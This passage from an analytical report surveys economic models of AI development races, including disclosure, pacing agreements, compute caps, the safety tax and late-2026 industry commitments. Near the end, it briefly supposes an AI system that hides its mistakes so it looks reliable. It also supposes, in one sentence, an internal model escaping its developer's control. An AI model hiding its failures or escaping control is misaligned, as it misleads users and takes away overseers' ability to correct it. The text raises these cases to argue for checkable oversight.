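Revealing capabilities can therefore have opposite effects. If rivals discover that they are far apart, the danger is low, but if they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. Luck matters most when the race is close. When m is 3, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a developer's odds of winning, so equally capable rivals each keep a safety level of 0.74 instead of abandoning all precautions.

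In these examples, only the leader becomes more careful when information is public, although Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that public information stops weak laggards from cutting corners. When m is 6, evenly matched rivals each choose a safety level of 0.37. With a gap of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.63 and the laggard 0.29. The risk falls because the careful leader usually wins.

### Is secrecy safer?

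Whether public information helps overall depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and on what they would have done without knowing. Emery-Xu and colleagues chart an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. In it, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and less safe above that.

The paper's formula for private information, however, gives the wrong answer when all competitors have the same capability and know it. Private and public information should then lead to the same choices, because there is nothing left to reveal. Equally capable rivals choose 2/(em) under public information, but the private formula gives about a third less. It therefore exaggerates the danger of secrecy when luck matters. The table compares it with an approximate solution calculated directly from the model's payoffs.

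| Decisiveness (m) | Private information, published formula | Private information, from the payoffs | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| 6 | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| Higher score always wins | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the corrected figures, secrecy is safer at both of the lower levels of decisiveness, and the reversal disappears from this example. A strong developer that can't see whether a rival is close has less reason to cut safety than one that knows it is in a tie. Public information can still be safer, even in the 2013 model, when enmity is low and capabilities are similar. But the claim that luck generally makes public information safer needs better support.

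The softer contest rule still weakens the 2013 warning, because it makes discovering a close rival much less dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* also traces the problem to the 2013 model's contest rule, under which rivals know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and doing slightly more wins everything. Developers who don't know what the final breakthrough requires can't calculate so precisely.

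Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the United States was unsure of its rival's position. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

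These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't test it. The missile race is also an odd example to use against secrecy, because the Americans were alarmed partly by a false public claim.

### Receiving a rival's findings

Rivals can learn from a benchmark score how far a developer has got, but a published method can also help them advance. Gan studies an extreme case of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them work from one shared frontier.

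In Gan's model, publication removes both forces that make labs race. A lab's published findings advance its rivals as much as itself, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three however fast it works.

A shared frontier removes the hazard externality. A lab working separately bears the whole cost of its own delay but removes only a third of the danger that a common delay would remove. On a shared frontier, the same restraint delays everyone's arrival by only a third as much, so the lab's cost of waiting and the reduction in danger are both a third of what they would be under a common delay. The lab therefore weighs them in the same proportion as the industry would.

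The labs therefore slow to the pace of the best common rule. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this benchmark. A lab that published late would keep a head start, and with the baseline's decisiveness, a six-month head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Labs could also keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read what domestic labs publish unless something prevented it.

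The model also assumes that sharing doesn't make research more productive. The shared frontier advances with the average of the labs' efforts, so three labs that share everything go no faster than one lab working alone at the same research share. Real labs that shared their work would avoid repeating one another's. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared competitions in which entrants could see one another's solutions with periods in which they could not, and found that disclosure can speed up progress at the frontier. If labs published everything but didn't cut their research, the race could become faster and more dangerous.

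How much labs would cut depends on why they do research. In Gan's model, a lab gains nothing from a better product before the takeoff period ends. A real lab might keep working on shared technology to earn money from customers, even if the work gives it no advantage over its rivals.

### A pact between leader and laggard

Sharing can also reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states that accumulate discoveries in AI. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

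Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the pact ends permanently and they return to competing.

Both states can gain if the leader shares its technology and the laggard stops its own research. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader no longer risks losing. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader is doing research and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

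The paper works through an example in which a discovery is worth 0.9 per period and research costs 1. Research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the final breakthrough. Winning the race is then worth 1 per period, while losing costs 4. The pact's success depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

| Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard breaks the pact because it has a good chance of catching up |
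| 2 discoveries | The pact holds |
| 3 or more | The leader breaks the pact because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat |

Raising the stakes can make cooperation easier. If the penalty for losing is only 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader never offers it because it has less to fear from a race. The upper limit on the gap also disappears when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a laggard far enough behind then has no reason to keep competing.

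Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because the leader would pull further ahead with every discovery. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before then, so the agreement could collapse at the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race. Payments do work in some cases, including some in which sharing fails.

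The pact doesn't require either side to have perfect information about the other. It can sometimes hold even if the laggard could do research in secret, provided that accidents are harmful enough or the final breakthrough is far enough away. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand them over one at a time on a fixed schedule. Such a pact may still collapse through bad luck, because a leader with no recent discoveries may have nothing left to share.

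The historical model for the pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty isn't the only reason, since alliances also protected many of the countries without nuclear weapons. Some studies have even found that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons.

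An AI pact would face a harder version of that problem. The same methods often improve both ordinary products and the most powerful systems, so giving them to a laggard would also prepare it better to race. The pact also wouldn't slow the leader's progress towards transformative AI. It would remove one source of accidents, but if the main danger comes from the leader's final system, the laggard's restraint helps only if the leader becomes more careful once its lead is more secure.

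### Benchmarks, findings and internal progress

Benchmark results mostly show how developers compare. The race models imply that these results are most dangerous when they show that rivals are level, as several leading developers were in late 2026. Withholding scores would probably do little to reduce this danger, because developers can test any rival product that is on sale, but it would deprive customers and regulators of useful information.

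Publishing research findings requires more caution. If only one lab publishes its capability methods, it gives up an advantage without changing its rivals' incentive to keep theirs secret, and it may help a laggard become strong enough to gamble. Gan's result supports immediate publication by everyone, not occasional releases of older work. Getting everyone to publish would probably need enforcement. Requiring labs to reveal how much computing power they use for safety is a separate policy that makes no findings public and doesn't remove the incentive to race.

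Internal progress is harder for rivals to observe than released products. Developers could report it confidentially to a regulator, which would then know how close the danger was without revealing to each lab exactly how much it had to do to win. But confidential reports would not reassure rivals who will slow down only if they can see the others doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Any disclosure meant to reassure rivals would also have to be verifiable, since a developer could exaggerate its lead to discourage them, as Khrushchev did.

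## Can rivals hold back on condition that the others do?

A developer that would slow down if its rivals did could promise to hold back for as long as they do. The players in the toy game and in Gan's model can't make that promise, because they choose once and never get to respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms respond to each other at every moment, and find that a conditional promise can then hold without a contract or government to enforce it.

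### Racing past the safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum). At full speed, its capability rises by one unit per unit of time. The safety threshold is the highest capability that existing safety work can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no danger while the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the danger may grow as the frontier rises further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.

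Until a disaster, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's profit therefore rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving at speed g to stay on the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth, but it exposes them to the hazard, which lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the firms prefer pacing to racing when

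hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A higher cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. If this firm slows from full speed to g, its own profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down is still worthwhile if

hazard > (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The table applies their formulas and their discount rate of 3 to a firm that currently earns profit at a rate of 100.

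| Hazard | Value of each firm if both pace | Value of each firm if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 43 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 40 | 34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 40 | 31 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms are better off racing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The public might still want them to, but its losses don't reduce their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of those losses.

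At 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but either pacing or racing can last, much as in a stag hunt. At 1.2, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because whichever firm was ahead would do better to slow down. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't hold back the frontier by slowing down, because the rival would advance it anyway.

The cutoffs can be very high. If the unit of time is a year, racing multiplies the firms' profits by 2.7 each year and pacing multiplies them by 1.6. These firms would pace only if racing carried at least a 39 percent chance of disaster each year. If racing added only 10 percentage points to annual profit growth, a hazard of 10 percent a year would be enough to make them pace. Whether developers hold back voluntarily therefore depends heavily on how much money they expect to make from speed.

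Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because the firms then gain less by racing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, lowers them to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

For a hazard that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and apply the same cutoffs to it. More patient firms are more willing to pace in this case, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

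### Why a leader may wait

A leader that slows down loses a valuable lead as its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which slowing down is still worthwhile. The effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader moves at half speed while the follower races, they are level after 0.2 units of time. The follower's racing adds no danger during this period because the follower is still behind the frontier.

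Suppose again that the leader earns profit at a rate of 100. It is worth 34.5 if it races immediately, and 37.0 if it waits and both firms pace once they are level. If it waits but the follower keeps racing after catching up, it is worth only 34.0, because it has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. The leader should wait only if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level.

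An agreement to hold back that would have worked early in a race can fail once the frontier is far above the threshold, because the firms would have to pause and stay exposed to danger while safety caught up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, level firms would pause for at most 0.12 units of time, or about six weeks if the unit is a year. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would race forever, even though they would have paced had they started on the threshold. The pause is short partly because a discount rate of 3 makes firms extremely impatient. At a rate of 1.5, they would pause for up to 0.28 units.

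### The threat behind the promise

Firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. When each can see the other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival speeds up too. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the firm that speeds up gives up an outcome worth 40 for one worth 34.

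A threat to race deters a rival only if the firm making it would carry it out. Up to the higher cutoff, racing is the best response to a rival that races, so the threat is believable. Fudenberg and Koh prove that within this range, firms on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers both pacing to both racing. This also holds for other profit functions, as long as each firm's capability raises its own profit fast enough and doesn't raise its rival's.

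Gan concludes, by contrast, that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common rule's pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, labs set their research shares once, so a lab that breaks the pledge keeps its whole advantage. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they can respond to a rival but need time to notice what it has done and change their own plans.

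Another drawback of a grim trigger is that a developer could start a permanent race by mistaking a rival's good benchmark result for a broken promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's other strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, the leader waits if that is worthwhile, and both then pace. This strategy sustains pacing under the same condition as the grim trigger, so the firms need not threaten a permanent race.

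The agreement that best serves two firms' interests could be more dangerous than pacing. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, the firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come later. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would meet the conditions for this.

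### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Rivals see the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it begins to affect profits and danger.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed. The cheating firm earns the higher profits until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms therefore keep pacing only if the lag L is below a critical length. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example, again with a constant hazard.

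| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | If the unit of time is a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | About 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | About 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | About 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | About 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

At the critical lag for a hazard of 0.9, a cheating firm would be 0.3 units ahead when its rival found out. Its profits would then be about 36 percent higher than if the two were racing with neither ahead. More patient firms can tolerate more secrecy, because they give more weight to the safe profits they would lose. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 would raise the critical lag at that hazard to 1.4.

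The model probably understates how much a developer could gain from secrecy. Its firms can never move faster than speed 1, whereas a real developer can use a hidden AI system to speed up its own research. The hidden lead would then grow faster than L(1 − g), so rivals would have to detect cheating sooner. The model also assumes that undeployed systems are harmless, but a system used only for internal research could still escape the developer's control.

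Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with evaluators who work inside a developer, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes requiring every frontier developer to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. To support a conditional promise, evaluators would have to tell rivals whether the developer was keeping to the agreed pace, but they wouldn't have to reveal how its models worked or exactly how far ahead it was.

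### What rivals need to see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's capability is enough to tell whether it is holding back, because both firms also know where the safety threshold is. In practice, evaluators can measure many capabilities but have no agreed way to measure this threshold, the highest capability that current alignment methods can handle. Two developers could agree on how powerful a new model was and still disagree about whether building it broke their agreement. The developer that built it would have a reason to overstate its safety work, since a higher threshold would let it go faster.

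A promise about computing power avoids part of this problem. Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that each lab puts into capability research. An observer could check that share during a project, before any new capability appeared. But a developer can use the same chips for capability or safety research, so it could describe capability work as safety work. A limit on all research would remove this loophole but would also restrict alignment research.

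A lab can keep a promise to spend more on safety and still race, so seeing a rival's safety spending rise isn't enough to show that it is holding back. Gan calculates what would happen if every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5 percent. Racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking all the computing power that had served customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If a common rule also set the best pace for the labs, the same safety share would bring the risk down to about 4 percent.

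The quality of safety work is the hardest thing for a rival to judge, but a promise can be designed not to depend on it. If a developer promises to stop until its next model is safe enough, its rivals have to trust its safety assessment, whereas they only have to trust a measurement if it promises to use no more than a fixed amount of computing power for AI research. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree along similar lines. Amodei favours blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching progress in safety, while the AI Futures Project considers caps on computing power for AI research more promising. A cap is easier to use as the condition of a promise, although someone still has to judge the quality of safety work to decide how strict the cap should be.

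### Slowing down alone

A developer may also slow down without waiting for its rivals to agree. In Gan's baseline, each of the three labs puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the labs would achieve if all three cut to that level.

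Most of the benefit comes from the danger that the restrained lab no longer creates. By Gan's formula, the risk would be about 61 percent if its rivals kept their original pace, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. With milder restraint, one lab acting alone achieves only a slightly larger share of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did the same, so the lab achieves 30 percent of the common rule's reduction.

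The rivals respond weakly because one lab's restraint affects them in two opposite ways. Each becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But its chance of winning also becomes more sensitive to speed as that chance rises (from a third towards a half, if there are three labs), which gives it more reason to speed up. If one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab's business is worth without it. That multiple is three with three labs and eight with four. If the prize is worth less than that, the rivals speed up.

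Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, which bind a firm to a choice in advance, can improve welfare in some environments. The earlier example in which firms share a fixed pool of resources shows one way this could happen. With two firms and no commitment, each spends about 21 percent of its budget on speed. If one visibly commits to 15 percent, the other does best by cutting its share to about 19 percent, because a safer race is worth more to it and it has less reason to end the race quickly. The committing firm's expected payoff rises from 16.7 to 17.8 points, even though its rival becomes more likely to win. If it committed to 9 percent instead, its rival would cut to about 17 percent, but the committing firm's payoff would drop to about 15 points.

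A firm can gain more than it loses by holding back, but only up to a point, and only if rivals believe its restraint will last. Restraint also achieves less when the danger comes entirely from the most advanced system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with its rival removes no danger by slowing down if the rival keeps racing. The firm would do better to promise to slow down only if its rival does, because an unconditional promise gives up the threat to keep racing, which might have stopped the rival.

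### The promises of late 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between rivals, but it has few of the features that make a conditional promise work. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It does not limit speed, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

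A company could follow the whole accord while racing, and its rivals might learn nothing about its pace from the audits. But if the companies later agreed to limit their research, the auditors already inside each company could check compliance.

Some of Anthropic's promises concern speed. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects that included alignment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic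 calls this commitment an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment and considers it badly inadequate.

The delay in pretraining slows progress by much less than six weeks because the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland considers probably slightly too low. The 14-day wait could matter more, since Lifland estimates that it would postpone AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period. With the decisiveness in Gan's baseline, a four-week gain would improve a rival's odds against Anthropic by about 7 percent, and a three-day gain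 would improve them by less than 1 percent. The pretraining delay therefore does little harm to Anthropic's chances in the race, so it is weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

These steps don't depend on what rivals do. Amodei hopes that others will copy them in a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract employees and customers and competitors have to follow their example. A developer's safety framework could instead include an explicit condition, such as one allowing it to relax its precautions if a rival released a comparable model without them. Such a clause would work like the threat to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To deter rivals and not just excuse the developer, it would need a trigger that both sides could observe. An outside evaluator would be better placed than the developer to decide when a rival had set it off.

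Amodei also proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone near-complete automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In Gan's model, if all three labs halved their capability research, they would arrive about four months later and the risk would fall from 75 to 66 percent. That delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

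Developers that tried to agree on a pace among themselves could also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Gan notes that US authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case. Gan argues for treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output.

An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese rivals. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His concern resembles the position of the leader in the example whose follower keeps racing after catching up. That leader does slightly better by racing. Lifland would have developers pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks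 failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

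## What changes if alignment work also makes the product better?

Most race models assume that safety work slows a developer down and brings in no revenue from customers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, developers that follow safety precautions pay a cost and advance more slowly than those that don't.

The assumption that safety work reduces performance may be wrong for AI products. Customers want a system that follows instructions, doesn't invent results and can be trusted with access to their email or code. Alignment research can help with all three. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats safety as one aspect of performance. Its example is models that reason in writing before they answer, which makes them more capable and easier to oversee.

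Customers may also abandon a developer they catch cutting corners. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that is caught sells nothing. Suppose a round's sales are worth 100, precautions cost 10, and cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, a careful developer earns 40 after paying for its precautions, while a careless one earns 60 if it isn't caught. Leaving aside any prize for winning the race, being careful earns more on average if the chance of being caught is more than a third.

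### How much would buyers have to pay?

Adding sales to the 2013 model gives a rough idea. When teams in that model know nothing about capabilities, cutting safety s by a tiny amount ε gains a team seε/μ and costs it ε/n, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and μ is the spread of their capabilities. Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that customers pay R for each point of safety, whoever wins the race. The cut then also costs the team Rε in sales. Setting the gain equal to the total cost gives

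s = μ/(en) + μR/e

or total safety if this is more than 1. The teams would do best as a group with total safety, so the shortfall without customers is 1 − μ/(en). Customers close this share of it:

R / (e/μ − 1/n)

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, an R of 0.1 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6, which closes a fifth of the gap to total safety. Closing the whole gap would take an R of 0.5, so customers would have to pay half the value of a safe victory for total safety. With five teams, an R of 0.1 closes only an eighth of the gap.

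The result therefore depends on how large sales are relative to the prize for winning the race. A developer that expects winning to be worth a hundred times its present business would hardly change its behaviour to please today's customers.

### Competition between firms that use AI

Many companies that sell AI products build them on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider whose model serves m competing firms. Accidents cost these firms money through penalties or damage to their reputations. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

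The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm but suits its product better. The strength of competition, γ, runs from almost 0, when the firms' products are very different, to almost 1, when they are nearly interchangeable.

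Each firm adds to the provider's training until the total reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b is the accident cost per sale without extra training, β is how quickly training reduces that cost, and λ is the price of training data. A is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. If the provider has already supplied more than this amount, the firm adds nothing.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when those customers switch firms, so each firm invests more in safety than the industry would jointly choose. In the toy game, by contrast, the chance to take points from a rival made developers go faster.

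The table uses Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, so doubling the training data halves the accident costs. It shows the level that two firms choose for values of γ from 0.5 to 100, assuming that the provider supplies less than the firms want.

| Firms | γ | Safety level firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 101 | 75 | 104 |
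| 5 | 0.5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 80 | 39 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 62 | 21 | 51 |

Adding firms lowers the level of safety training each one chooses, even as it widens the gap between that level and the one that would maximize industry profit. With more rivals, each firm sells less and earns less on each sale, so it gains less from safety training.

Market welfare is industry profit plus the benefit to consumers. Firms invest more than the welfare optimum only when

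γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2.

Two firms can never meet this condition. Three firms meet it if γ is above about 0.78, and ten firms meet it if γ is above about 0.42. By this measure, competition therefore produces too much safety only when several firms sell similar products.

The provider in the main model pays nothing for accidents, but a safer model lets it charge higher fees. Because it gets only part of the extra value, it may invest too little. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and must quadruple its data to double the benefit to firms. While the firms are also investing, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so their products may end up just as safe, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If there are enough firms, the provider may do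 so much training that they add none.

Making the provider share the firms' existing liability changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. A legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in the model, though a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI.

Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Counting that harm can raise or lower the best level of safety. It can lower it because safer AI is cheaper to use, and wider use brings more of the accidents that training can't prevent. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes, so the finding that firms overinvest doesn't apply to the dangers in the other race models.

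### When a cheaper technique makes AI safer

Researchers may hope to make AI safer by reducing the cost of safety. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) asks whether safety breakthroughs always produce safer systems. A developer with a better technique can be safer at the same performance, or perform better at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can lead developers to use the whole gain for performance, an extreme case of risk compensation. They use it for safety once they reach a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive.

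The 2013 model can illustrate this too. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team gives up 0.5 points of speed for 0.5 points of safety. Suppose a new technique gives every team 0.1 points of safety without slowing anyone down. Each team then gives up only 0.4 points of speed, and total safety stays at 0.5. If the technique provides 0.6 points, the teams drop all their other precautions and can't go any faster, so safety rises to 0.6.

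If a technique instead reduces the speed lost per point of safety by a fifth, the teams still give up 0.5 points of speed but get 0.625 points of safety. In this example, researchers therefore do more good by reducing how much additional precautions slow teams down than by providing a small amount of safety that doesn't slow them down at all.

Modeling Cooperation concludes, much as Stafford and colleagues do, that small improvements may help most when developers are already careless. The model leaves out safety research that also moves the boundary, for example by showing developers how to build more capable systems. If research did this, developers at the boundary would use some of the gain to improve performance.

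### Computing power and the safety tax

A safety tax is the performance or speed that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The Chinese developer Moonshot measured one when it released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because anyone would be able to download the model. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts.

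The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement by taking the precaution. The precaution also put K3.1 Pro behind a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent. Security companies might pay for those lost points, but most customers probably wouldn't notice them. The tax could be much higher for a precaution that weakened ordinary coding.

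Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the safety tax affects a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They use

safety = A × (safety computing)^α × performance^(−θ)

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

where safety is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how much each benefits from extra computing power. These symbols are separate from Tsoy's. A high θ means a large safety tax, because safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. θ can be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market, as may be true of self-driving cars.

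If a developer doubles both kinds of computing power, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5, but fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if

θ > α/β.

If alignment work improves the product enough, a tax on chips would make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, by contrast, a developer becomes safer by doing less capability research.

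Subsidising one developer can also help or harm. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety, but a small one may only intensify the race. The large subsidy works because the prize in the model doesn't grow with performance. If it did, the favoured developer would have a reason to keep improving performance.

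Giving the money to the most careful developer isn't always best either, since its rival may cut corners to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that thinks safety is hard is the better choice when its rival thinks safety is far easier. When the developers' views are closer, the subsidy can do more harm than good. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving many numerical examples of the model, but did not prove them.

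### Failures that buyers can't see

Buyers can reward a developer only for safety they notice. A customer will soon notice if a system ignores instructions, but may never see a failure that occurs once in a million requests. Someone who makes a thousand requests has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it, while a developer handling a billion should expect about a thousand such failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between mainstream AI research, which improves average performance, and alignment research, which must limit the worst outcomes.

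In the illustration with R, customers increase safety because the work they pay for also reduces the chance of catastrophe. If they pay only for work that does not affect that chance, R drops out of the condition for catastrophic risk, and two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 stay at 0.5. A developer could even do less of the hidden work if it moved its alignment researchers to problems that customers complain about.

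Some work may improve both alignment and the product. Training a system to admit that a task failed helps its users, and might also make it more honest when nobody is checking. But a system that has learned to hide its mistakes would also look reliable to customers, so sales figures can't show whether a system is honest or hiding its mistakes.

Developers may also have reasons not to look for hidden problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may discourage companies from doing or publicising research that could hurt sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

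Pressure from regulators, employees or the public may not solve this. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer responding to outsiders will choose the least burdensome measures that satisfy them, which may not be those that reduce risk most. It therefore favours techniques that outsiders can check even if the developer isn't sincerely trying to make them work.

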